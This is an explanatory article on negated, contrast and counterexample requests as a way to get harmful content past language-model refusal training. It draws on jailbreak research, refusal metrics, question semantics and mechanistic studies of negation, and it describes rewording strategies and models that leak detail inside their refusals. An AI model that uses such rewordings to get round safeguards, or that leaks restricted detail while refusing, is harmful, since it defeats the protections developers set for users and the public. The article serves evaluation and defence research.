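# Negated and contrastive requests as a weakness of refusal training in language models

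## Refusal training and the kinds of request in question

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this in pretraining, from a vast body of text that includes harmful information. Developers then train the model further, in post-training, to be an assistant that follows instructions. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

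A user can ask for harmful content directly, by naming it, or indirectly, by asking what not to do, for a bad example, or for the opposite of a safe answer. The indirect requests can obtain content that the direct request would not, although the information is the same. The requests differ in logical form, meaning how operators such as "not" and "opposite of" structure them, rather than in subject matter.

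### How refusal training works

The simplest method is imitation. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix these pairs into a larger set of ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce both kinds of response. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, did this with a small Llama 3 model and about 10,000 refusals, some to unsafe requests and others to questions that were unanswerable or badly posed. They also used about 1,000 requests that resemble the refused ones but deserve an answer.

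Preference training can follow, in which developers supply two answers to the same request and training raises the probability of the better one. For a harmful request, the better answer is the refusal. In early trials, Jain and colleagues found that preference training did not produce the refusals they wanted unless the model had first trained on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

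*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI combined examples and rewards. For o1 and o3, OpenAI attached a written safety policy to each training request and had a model reason over the policy before answering. A second model filtered out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained on the requests without the policy, so the model had to learn to apply the policy on its own. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for refusing correctly.

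GPT-5 got a different reward. A grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A very helpful answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing. For illustration, a curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and earn 0.2, while a refusal that offers a useful alternative might earn 0.7. The model can still refuse, but it can also answer fully or stay general where detail would be dangerous. The grader judges what the model wrote, whereas the older reward depended on whether the model had correctly classified the request as safe or unsafe, which is a substantial change for requests with disguised aims.

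No training set contains every harmful request, so the model has to generalize from its examples to requests it never saw. It is not obvious which rule the model learns, because thousands of refusals are consistent with "withhold this information", with "turn away users who sound malicious" and with "refuse when these words appear". Yuan and colleagues show that o3 refused one wording of a request but fully answered another that asked for the same information.

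Refusal training can also extend to some new kinds of request but not others. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on refusals in five subject domains. The trained model complied with almost none of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, even after 19 kinds of linguistic alteration. However, it did much worse than the original model on adversarial prompts from outside the five domains. Those prompts were both adversarial in style and new in subject, so the result does not show which of the two caused the failure.

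Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offered an early explanation of such gaps. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and proposed two causes. The first was competing objectives, where the training that makes a model capable and obliging conflicts with the training that makes it safe. The second was "mismatched generalization", where safety training fails to reach a domain in which the model is capable. Pretraining covers nearly everything people write, including kinds of request that developers didn't think to include in refusal training. The model answers these requests competently instead of refusing them.

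The three researchers used these ideas to design attacks, which succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the developers' own test sets. They argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the underlying model, and that scaling alone would not close the gap. The models they tested are long obsolete, and a working attack is only modest evidence for the theory that inspired it. Still, the hypothesis suggests how a request's logical form could affect refusal. Models learn to handle "not" and "opposite of" in pretraining, but if nearly all the refusal examples name the harm directly, models may fail to refuse when harmful content is requested through those operators.

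### How current models refuse

Early chat models refused with a stock reply, usually an apology and a statement that they could not help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 responses. The models did not comply in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm or illegality of the act, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's policy, and 1% cited a lack of ability.

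The bare refusals came disproportionately from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, often in near-template wording, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Newer models also tend to offer something beyond the refusal itself. In 39% of refusals, the model offered a safer substitute for what the user had asked, which is consistent with the shift from bare refusals toward explanations and alternatives that *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes in recent post-training research.

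Li and colleagues scored each response by what it provided, because a response may begin with a refusal and then give the requested material, or begin by agreeing and then not give it. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will therefore miscount refusals.

The model's own refusal is also only one layer of protection in a commercial product. OpenAI (September 2026) also lists separate safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. In a post on biology safeguards, Anthropic (August 2026) describes classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5 and reroute some of them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. When a classifier stops a request, the user can't tell from that whether the first model would have refused it.

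### Four ways to ask about a houseplant

Suppose a developer considered killing houseplants a serious harm and trained a model to refuse requests for methods of doing it. A user could still raise the subject in several ways.

| Type of request | What the user asks for | What a full answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | How to kill a houseplant | Ways to kill the plant |
| Negated request | What never to do to a houseplant | Much the same ways, as warnings |
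| Contrast request | A care plan and its opposite | A sound plan and a ruinous one |
| Counterexample request | A bad care plan for a gardening class | A ruinous plan, presented as a mistake |

A plain request states the harmful aim, while a negated request states a protective one and so reads as a request for safety advice. In a contrast request, the user can describe only the acceptable half and ask for its "opposite", leaving the model to work out the harmful half. In a counterexample request, the user openly asks for the bad plan but gives a reason for wanting it, either to teach people or to train a classifier that catches bad plans.

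All of these requests have honest uses, most obviously the negated request. Nearly everyone who asks what never to do to a houseplant wants to keep one alive. So a developer cannot simply train the model to refuse every request containing "never".

Negated requests differ from negative instructions about the answer. A user who writes "explain how to care for a houseplant, and do not mention fertilizer" is restricting the reply, and a model that mentions fertilizer anyway has failed to follow an instruction. In a negated request, the "never" is part of the question, so a model that follows the request perfectly will list the damaging acts. Changes of grammatical form, such as putting a request in the past tense, have also got around refusals, but they are different from negation. Asking how people killed houseplants in the past changes only the tense of the plain request.

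### Where a refusal can fail

To refuse correctly, the model must process the negation, detect the harm, select a refusal, and generate an answer that withholds the harmful content. Distinguishing these steps is useful because failures at each one look different and need different fixes, although a language model does not run them as four separate routines.

If the model overlooks "never", it treats the negated request as the plain one and refuses. This accidentally keeps the methods from someone who wants to kill a plant, but it also leaves the plant's owner without advice. Reading the request correctly establishes only that the user wants warnings. Those warnings could still amount to instructions, so a model that reads requests more accurately will not necessarily refuse the right ones.

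In the case from Yuan and colleagues, o3's error seems to have been a failure to recognize the request as dangerous. Its written reasoning treated the request as a technical calculation in the wording it answered, but identified dangerous instructions and cited the policy in the wording it refused. When GPT-5 was given the wording that o3 had answered, its reasoning described the details as highly actionable, and it withheld them. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what causes a model's output, but here it fits the behavior.

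A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. Whether it refuses depends largely on the strength of the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations, though *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Jain and colleagues trained a model to begin every response with a marker, one for refusals and another for ordinary answers. The probability of the refusal marker measures how close the model is to refusing, and a developer can choose the threshold above which it must refuse. Raising the threshold can therefore turn a refusal into an answer without changing how the model reads the request.

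The marker did not guarantee that a refusal would follow, and a refusal that does follow can still fail in how it is written. The safety report (or "system card") that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 documents this. On some harmful requests, the model declined the explicit question but then gave related practical detail in a response meant to reduce harm. In another test, it repeatedly declined to produce a list of invented supporters, but its refusals described how someone could construct one. Refusals that offer help may be more prone to this than bare ones. In the houseplant case, the natural alternative to a method for killing the plant is advice on keeping it alive, and good advice includes what to avoid, which also reveals what could kill it.

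### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Researchers measure refusal with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and its rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model declines.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

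1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 40%. This is only a rough guide because it assumes the tries are independent, and real attackers learn from their failures. The number of tries allowed varies widely between tests. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers to each request and graded each one separately, while in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times.

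Even with the attempts stated, the figure is uninformative alone, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a result close to this case. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political requests cut its rate of unsafe responses across a broader set of harms from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 2% to 74%. Some of what the model learned from political requests may have transferred to other subjects, though a good part of the improvement could equally come from the model refusing almost anything that looks sensitive.

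A low over-refusal rate can also mislead on its own, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. Anthropic reports results on both harmful and benign requests for Fable 5.1. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single-message harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. With the instructions used on Anthropic's own website, harmless responses rose to 99.53% and refusals of benign requests rose slightly, to 0.34%.

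The two rates tend to move together. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding of a 0.89 rank correlation, across 32 leading models, between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal. In the work of Jain and colleagues, moving the threshold also trades one error for the other, although adding harmless look-alikes to the training data gave better trade-offs. The rates do not always move together, however. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

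Testing how a model handles negated requests requires including them in both the harmful and the harmless test sets. If the harmful set contains only plain requests, it will not reveal the weakness, however low the attack success rate. If the harmless set has no negated requests, a model could pass by refusing every question about what to avoid. The grader also has to judge answers that look like safety advice. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses that discouraged the dangerous act, because they contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them. The difficulty is clearest in a list of things never to do to a houseplant, where the same sentence can be both the warning and the method.

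## When a question and its negation have the same answer

A list of things never to do to a houseplant can contain the same facts as a list of ways to kill one. Whether the two requests have the same answer depends on what counts as an answer. Linguists and philosophers have studied this in detail, and much of their work starts from the idea that a person who understands a question knows what would answer it, even without knowing which answer is true.

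Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, built this idea into a formal grammar. For him, "who walks?" stands for a set of propositions ("Mary walks", "John walks" and so on), and the person who answers chooses among them. Karttunen (1977), in *Syntax and Semantics of Questions*, limited the set to true propositions. One of his reasons was the verb "tell". If John told Mary who passed the test, what he told her was true, but he can tell her that Bill passed even if Bill failed. Karttunen admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hamblin's version, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* treats the difference as inessential.

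On both accounts, "which acts kill the plant?" and "which acts do not?" are different questions because their sets of answers have no proposition in common. For example, "freezing kills it" is in the first set, and "freezing does not kill it" is in the second.

The two questions have the same complete answer only under a stricter idea of completeness. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1982), in *Semantic Analysis of "Wh"-Complements*, argued for this stricter idea by asking what it takes to know who walks. Suppose only Bill walks, and John believes Bill and Suzy both do. John is right about Bill, but he doesn't know who walks. Now suppose John is right about Bill and unsure about Suzy. He wouldn't say he knows who walks in this case either, and Groenendijk and Stokhof saw no reason to disagree. So knowing who walks includes knowing who doesn't.

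*Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1984) bases a general theory on exhaustive answers of this kind. The exhaustive answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so the question divides the possibilities into cells, one for each answer. Logicians call such a division a partition.

### Three acts and eight possibilities

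A person might water a houseplant daily, freeze it overnight, or dust its leaves. Each act either kills the plant or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities.

| Acts that kill the plant | Acts that do not |
|---|---|
| None | Watering, freezing, dusting |
| Watering | Freezing, dusting |
| Freezing | Watering, dusting |
| Dusting | Watering, freezing |
| Watering, freezing | Dusting |
| Watering, dusting | Freezing |
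| Freezing, dusting | Watering |
| Watering, freezing, dusting | None |

A complete answer to either question identifies one row, and anyone who knows one column can fill in the other. For example, a gardener who learns that dusting is the only harmless act of the three also learns that the other two are deadly.

The result holds for any number of acts. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, put two possibilities in the same cell when the question cannot distinguish them. Let *K*(*x*) mean that act *x* kills the plant. For "which acts kill the plant?", possibilities *w* and *v* share a cell if and only if

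for every act *x*, *K*(*x*) has the same truth value in *w* as in *v*.

Replacing *K*(*x*) with "not *K*(*x*)" flips its truth value in both *w* and *v*, so the two values match after the change exactly when they matched before. The negative question therefore produces the same cells.

A negated request, such as "what should I never do to a houseplant?", needs one more step because it describes the harmful acts as things to avoid. Shan and ten Cate compare questions relative to shared knowledge. If everyone knows that the people going to a party are exactly those with invitations, "who is going?" and "who has an invitation?" have the same complete answers. Likewise, if both speakers assume that the acts to avoid are exactly the acts that kill the plant, the negated and plain requests make the same partition. That assumption is often only roughly true in real conversations.

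### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that everyone knows which acts are under discussion. Groenendijk and Stokhof recognized in 1982 that someone might know everyone who walks without knowing everyone who doesn't, if there are people he has not considered. If there are only three acts, a reader can find the harmful ones by subtracting the safe ones. This fails when the question covers every possible act, because a long list of safe treatments doesn't show which of the treatments missing from it are harmful. That limits what anyone can learn from ordinary care advice. The limit matters less for a negated request, whose answer names the harmful acts.

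A question with "which" and a noun can also have a different answer from its negation. Groenendijk and Stokhof showed that someone can know which men walk without knowing which men don't, because they mistake a non-walker for a man. Similarly, a gardener could know which fertilizers kill a plant but be wrong about which ones don't, because they mistake a harmless leaf polish for a fertilizer.

"Should" causes a different problem. "You should not turn the pot" normally means that you should leave it alone, which is a stronger claim than denying that you should turn it. "Should" and "should not" are therefore contraries, which means that they cannot both be true of an act but can both be false. Both are false if a plant owner has no reason either to turn the pot or to avoid turning it. With contradictories, such as "kills" and "does not kill", one must be true.

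Suppose watering a plant weekly, turning its pot and freezing it can each be required, forbidden or optional, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. "What should I do?" divides these into eight cells according to which acts are required, while "what should I not do?" divides them into eight different cells according to which acts are forbidden. If the complete answer to the first question is "water it weekly", turning and freezing could each still be forbidden or optional, so four possibilities remain. Sound care advice therefore does not reveal which acts are harmful just by omitting them. Forbidden acts are also not necessarily deadly, since good advice includes warnings about things that only spot the leaves or slow growth.

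People who ask "how" usually want one method that works rather than a complete list. Groenendijk and Stokhof (2010), in their handbook chapter *Questions*, give the example of a tourist who asks where she can buy an Italian newspaper. Any one shop that sells it will do, so several different answers are equally complete. Karttunen had attributed such cases to how people use questions, arguing that an asker may be content with less than the full answer. But the handbook chapter points out that ruling out one shop is also a partial answer to the full question, and it doesn't help the tourist find a newspaper.

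Someone who wants to kill a houseplant, like the tourist, needs only one reliable method, and learning that dusting won't work doesn't help. A list of things to avoid when caring for the plant can therefore answer the request for ways to kill it, even if the list is badly incomplete, as long as it includes one such method. But the list may include only things the plant may survive, such as drafts, hard water, low light and a cramped pot. The two requests can therefore give an ill-intentioned asker the same help even when their complete answers differ. They can also give that asker very different help even though they concern the same subject.

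Warnings can also be less specific than instructions. Kamp and Stokhof (2008) observe that a directive has to specify what someone should do or refrain from doing, while a warning has to identify a particular situation or event. "Frost kills it" is enough to make an owner bring a plant indoors, even if the owner doesn't know how cold it must get, or for how long, before the plant dies. Anyone who knows those details also knows that frost kills the plant. The extra detail hardly matters for a houseplant, since anyone can leave a pot outside in winter. But when a harmful act takes skill, a useful warning may leave out much of what someone would need to carry it out.

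The theory fits contrast and counterexample requests less well because they ask the model to compose something, such as a care plan and its opposite, or a bad plan to show a class. The handbook chapter calls questions of roughly this kind "open", meaning that people make up the answers as they go and judge them more as good or bad than as true or false. There is no fixed list of plans to divide into cells, and a plan can have many opposites. Comparing the answers themselves is a better way to judge what a contrast request has in common with a plain request.

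### The invariance standard

The equivalence nevertheless supports a simple standard for refusals. If the same information fully answers two requests, a rule about information must treat them alike. In symbols, let *I*(*r*) be the information in a full answer to request *r*, and let *D*(*r*) be the decision to answer or refuse. Under a rule about information, *D* depends only on *I*, so

if *I*(*r*₁) = *I*(*r*₂), then *D*(*r*₁) = *D*(*r*₂).

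This follows directly from the definition, but it provides a useful test. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a houseplant and then gives the same methods, in the same detail, as things never to do. Whatever its developer intended, the model is not following the rule "withhold this information". The standard does not settle whether the model should answer both requests or refuse both. (Moral judgments allow a similar check, since a model that calls an act wrong should deny that the act is permissible.)

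Outside small examples, two requests rarely have exactly the same answer, so a one-way version of the standard is more useful. If a full answer to one request includes everything that a rule would withhold from the answer to another, the rule has to withhold that material in both cases. This does not have to mean a complete refusal. When a request asks for a sound care plan contrasted with a ruinous one, the model can supply the sound plan and leave out the other. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 suits this version of the standard because it scores the answer itself.

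The standard also depends on when two pieces of information count as the same. Shan and ten Cate contrast theories that identify questions by their content with Higginbotham and May's theory, which identifies them by linguistic form. If questions are identified by content, "What is 16 plus 2?" and "What is 3 times 6?" are the same question because their answers are necessarily equivalent, but they are different questions if identified by form. A model that has learned to refuse particular wordings is closer to sorting questions by form.

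A workable rule for refusals would treat two requests as the same if someone could easily turn the answer to one into an answer to the other. For example, someone who reads "never leave it in the frost" immediately knows a way to kill the plant. Judging requests by form would let through any rewording, while judging them by content would treat two requests as the same even if nobody could discover the equivalence without a long proof.

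### Phrasing as evidence of intent

One objection is that a refusal rule need not depend only on the information requested. People also consider who is asking and why. A shop assistant might tell a customer what kills houseplants, but not a customer who has just threatened to kill a neighbor's plants. If phrasing is evidence of what the asker wants, it is reasonable for a model to take it into account.

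Linguists have good evidence that the choice between a positive and a negative question carries information about the speaker. Enguehard points out that the standard theories represent "is Ann married?" and "is Ann unmarried?" identically, although people use them differently. AnderBois (2016), in *Negation, alternatives, and negative polar questions in American English*, observes that positive and negative forms can ask the same question yet lead listeners to different conclusions about the speaker's attitude. Groenendijk and Stokhof's *Questions* suggests that because the negation doesn't change which answers are possible, speakers can use it for something else, such as showing that they fear the answer is no.

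The asker's goals matter too. Van Rooy and Šafářová, in *On Polar Questions*, cite medical questionnaires that ask whether a child is apathetic or is not eating properly. Nobody who wrote the form had evidence about that particular child. The questions are worded so that a "yes" helps the doctor reach a diagnosis. To measure this, van Rooy and Šafářová take the value of learning *q*, for someone with goal *g*, as the amount by which it raises the probability of *g*:

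*UV*(*q*) = *P*(*g* | *q*) − *P*(*g*)

A speaker tends to ask a yes-or-no question in the positive form when learning *q* would be more useful than learning "not *q*", and in the negative form when the reverse is true. This account does not extend easily to requests for lists. Learning that frost kills a plant is as useful to an owner who wants to save it as to someone who wants it dead, so the usefulness of the answer cannot distinguish them. The wording of the request may distinguish them, because people with bad aims are less likely to ask in a protective way when they have no reason to hide those aims.

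Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence. Let *M* mean that the asker intends misuse and *c* that the phrasing is cautious, as in "what should I never do to a houseplant?". Then

*P*(*M* | *c*) / *P*(not *M* | *c*) = [*P*(*M*) / *P*(not *M*)] × [*P*(*c* | *M*) / *P*(*c* | not *M*)]

The last factor compares how often the two groups use cautious phrasing. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 people who ask about harm to houseplants, 200 (2%) want to kill someone else's plant. Among the 9,800 honest askers, 60% use cautious phrasing and the rest ask plainly. At first, 10% of the ill-intentioned askers use cautious phrasing. After they learn that the model refuses plain requests and answers cautious ones, 90% do.

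| | Cautious phrasing | Plain phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest askers | 5,880 | 3,920 |
| Ill-intentioned askers, at first | 20 | 180 |
| Probability of misuse, at first | 0.34% | 4.4% |
| Ill-intentioned askers, after adapting | 180 | 20 |
| Probability of misuse, after adapting | 3.0% | 0.5% |

At first, cautious phrasing is good evidence of innocence. It divides the odds of misuse by six, lowering the probability from 2% to about 0.3%. It stops being evidence once 60% of ill-intentioned askers use it, the same share as honest askers. At 90%, cautious phrasing is evidence of misuse, and almost everyone the model refuses for asking plainly is honest.

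The evidence from phrasing weakens because people can easily change a few words, and the rule itself gives them a reason to do so when it makes the model refuse. The first refusal may be enough to suggest rephrasing. Some people ask on impulse and give up when the model refuses. But a developer who relies on phrasing should estimate *P*(*c* | *M*) for people who are already facing that rule, because conversations collected before it existed will make cautious phrasing look safer than it is.

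### The value of safety warnings

Even a weak signal of innocence may be enough when the answer is useful and the possible harm is small. An owner who asks what to avoid often can't look up the dangers one at a time because they don't know the names. Refusing all the cautious requests in the example would at first turn away 294 honest askers for every ill-intentioned one, and about 33 after the ill-intentioned askers adapt.

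Those ratios give a rough threshold. Answering does more good than harm if the harm from one misuse is less than the benefit to one honest asker multiplied by the number of honest askers per ill-intentioned one. Only harm that the answer adds should count, since some people would have found the information anyway. If one misuse does ten times as much harm as one warning does good, the model should answer both phrasings, before and after people adapt. If it does 1,000 times as much, the model should answer neither.

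Phrasing can change the decision only between those extremes. With a ratio of 100, the model should at first answer cautious requests and refuse plain ones. After people adapt, by the same calculation, it should do the opposite, but if the developer reversed the rule, people could switch back. For the most serious harms, then, the argument from intent gives little reason to depart from the invariance standard. It is strongest for moderate harms and for users who do not adapt.

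Warnings can be less specific than instructions, so a developer can sometimes avoid weighing the value of a warning against the harm it could enable. The model could say that frost kills the plant but withhold the exact temperature and time, however the request is phrased. Honest askers would still get most of what they need, and the model would treat requests for the same information alike. This fails when the general warning is enough to cause the harm, as it is for a plant that anyone can put outside. The developer must then weigh the warning's value against the harm.

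## How well language models read negation

A model has to interpret the negation in a request correctly to identify what a full answer would contain. It must detect the negating word and determine which part of the sentence it applies to, which linguists call its scope. In "I do not water the fern often", the "not" applies to "water the fern often", so the fern still gets some water. A model that detected the "not" but misjudged its scope might interpret the sentence to mean that the owner never waters the fern.

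Early language models often overlooked negation. Kassner and Schütze (2020) gave BERT and similar models pairs of sentences, one affirmative and one negated, with a word missing from each, and the models tended to fill both gaps with the same word. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that the problem persisted in larger models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. These models often missed negation, and they reasoned poorly with it when they did respond to it. As models grew, accuracy on NeQA, a set of negated questions (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), could rise, fall, or fall and then rise, depending on the model family and the prompt.

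A model may answer a negated question wrongly because it knows nothing about the subject, even if it read the negation correctly. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) therefore uses the term "negation blindness" only when a model understands the positive question but misses how negation changes it.

Models can also fail separately at the two steps of reading negation, which are finding the negating word and working out which words it affects (its scope). *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested both steps in two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, by showing each model ten solved examples and then a new sentence. The models found the negating word 62% and 64% of the time, no better than a simple baseline. Qwen3-4B scored 76% when asked to copy out the words in the scope, 33% when asked for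 only the last of those words, and zero when asked to mark every token (a word or piece of a word) with a 0 or a 1. A model that had worked out the scope should be able to name its last word, so these scores partly measure how well the model picked up the answer format. They are weak evidence about larger models that follow written instructions.

### Repeating the answer that "not" rules out

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test that included recent commercial models. They took questions about facts, logical reasoning and images from six existing benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This produced 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in the negation. For example, a pair about a picture of a houseplant might be "What is the color of the pot?" and "What is not the color of the pot?" If the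 pot is blue, any other color is a correct answer to the second question.

They counted only cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly, which fits the narrow definition of negation blindness. They then checked whether negating the question changed the answer and, if it did, whether the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as a color.

| Model | Repeated its original answer | Changed answers that were the right kind |
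|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, commercial models that are not their developers' most capable, both did worse than Gemma 3-27B, an open model. How often a model repeated its answer also varied widely with the material. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 26% of cases on one set of image questions and in 65% on one set of logic questions. When the models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind rather than nonsense.

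Models repeated their original answer to the negated question more often when they were more confident in it, even though a model that is confident the pot is blue should find it easy to name another color. The models also had default answers to negated questions. If a model's default answer for "not the color" is red, it will do well on blue pots and badly on red ones. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model changed its answer less often when the original answer was also its default.

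### How "not" changes the answer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between token positions, and neurons then transform it at each position. The model predicts the next token from its activations at the final position. To find where negation takes effect, Yoon and colleagues replaced parts of these activations with the matching parts from the paired question. If swapping one part moves the model back toward its original answer, that part carries some of the effect of "not".

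In Gemma 3-12B, very little of the effect of "not" traveled directly to the final position. The "not" first changed the activations at the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the color of", in layers 8 to 11. That information reached the final position in layers 22 to 25. There, negation shifted the activations in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting this shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases where the model had avoided it. The direction therefore works as a general signal that the question contains a negation, and later layers have to compute the new answer.

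They do this through three changes:

- Some attention heads put less weight on the words that point to the original answer, which weakens its retrieval.
- Other heads put more weight on the words that name the category, which keeps the answer a color.
- Some neurons raise the scores of particular candidates in that category, such as red.

These neurons promote similar candidates even when the original answers differ, which explains why a model tends to repeat certain substitutes. The process suppresses the original answer and promotes a usual substitute, with no step to ensure that the two differ. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation in which people use the original meaning to decide what to exclude.

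The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. One attention head in Gemma 3-12B cut its weight on the words pointing to the original answer from 36% to 9% in successful cases, and from 38% to 17% in failures. The researchers doubled the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons in 606 failed cases, and the model stopped giving its original answer in 41% of these cases. Many of these errors therefore occur because the model's response to "not" is too weak to change the output.

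The evidence on why confident answers resist correction is less complete. Yoon and colleagues did not find that the attention heads supported the original answer more strongly when correction failed in any of the four models they examined, and in Gemma 3-4B the heads supported it less. This counts against the explanation that the heads retrieve confident answers too strongly for the usual correction to overcome. The shared direction also had much weaker effects in Llama and Qwen than in Gemma at the layer chosen for the main comparison, so the detailed account is best supported for the Gemma models.

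### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Let *z* be the logits for the ordinary question and *z*<sub>not</sub> the logits for the negated one. The method exaggerates the difference between them to make a training target:

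*t* = *z* + β(*z*<sub>not</sub> − *z*)

With β = 1, the target is what the model produces for the negated question. ALiT picks the smallest β, from 1 to a cap of 20, at which another token beats the original answer by a required margin. That margin equals the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the ordinary question, so an answer the model is more confident in needs a bigger correction.

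Suppose a model scores blue at 10 and red at 6 for the color of the pot, and "not" changes these invented scores to 8 and 7. The model still answers blue. Blue led by 4 on the ordinary question, so red must now lead by 4. Each unit of β lowers blue by 2 and raises red by 1, which gives

(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, so β = 8/3 ≈ 2.7

The target scores are about 8.7 for red and 4.7 for blue. If blue had started at 7, the same changes would have left red ahead by 2, more than the required margin of 1, so the method would have used β = 1. Training moves the model toward the target while penalizing any change in its answers to ordinary questions.

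The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on one of the six benchmarks. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%. On the other five, it rose from 47% to 85%, which means much of the improvement carried over to subjects and formats outside the training data. Average scores on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

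Simpler training methods could also stop the model from repeating itself, but with worse side effects. Training on example answers taught it to rely on a few stock replacements, and a measure of answer diversity fell from 91% to 8% on the training benchmark. As a result, when the original answer was the model's favorite, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34%. Preference training changed nearly every answer, but more than half of the replacements on the training benchmark were the wrong kind of thing. A developer who trained a model on negated questions and measured only whether the answer changed would have chosen preference training.

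### A correct computation that later layers override

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found that models respond to "not" internally and then give the wrong answer, but they explain the failure differently. They studied six base models (pretrained but not post-trained), each with about 7 billion parameters. Their 648 pairs of prompts follow a few fixed templates. For a prompt such as "A houseplant that is not a succulent is a", they compared the model's logits for two possible next words, such as "fern", which is correct, and "cactus", which would be correct without the "not".

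The models preferred the right word on 92% to 97% of positive prompts but on only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Since there are two options, guessing would score about 50%. Zhou and colleagues then asked whether adding "not" at least moved the scores the right way. They called a model sensitive on a pair if the correct negated answer gained ground on the other answer when the "not" appeared:

(*fern* − *cactus*) with "not" > (*fern* − *cactus*) without it

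Suppose a model scores cactus 9 and fern 4 on the positive prompt, and cactus 7 and fern 6 on the negated one. It still picks cactus on the negated prompt, so it fails on accuracy, but it is sensitive to the negation because cactus's lead has shrunk from 5 to 1. Measured by sensitivity, the six models responded correctly to negation in 95% to 98% of pairs.

Saved versions of the model OLMo 2 from different points in its pretraining suggest that the models were not guessing between the two words, even though their accuracy was near 50%. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then rose and leveled off, while it was sensitive to "not" from an early stage. The early model was therefore systematically choosing the positive answer, and Zhou and colleagues argue that some of this bias remains in the finished models.

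The researchers traced the bias to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words commonly associated with the named concept even when "not" precedes it. To test this, they stopped the final position from drawing information from the rest of the prompt after a chosen layer. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested on, so the reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the late layers cannot be the whole explanation.

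Zhou and colleagues also asked how the part of the computation that handles negation correctly works. It may simply suppress words related to the negated concept, or it may construct a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid". They used a second language model to inspect the words that the middle layers promoted and suppressed. It found promoted words related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the concept itself in more than 30%. They conclude that construction is the main mechanism. However, far more words are related to "not a gas" than to "gas", so the second model may have found words related to the negated phrase more easily.

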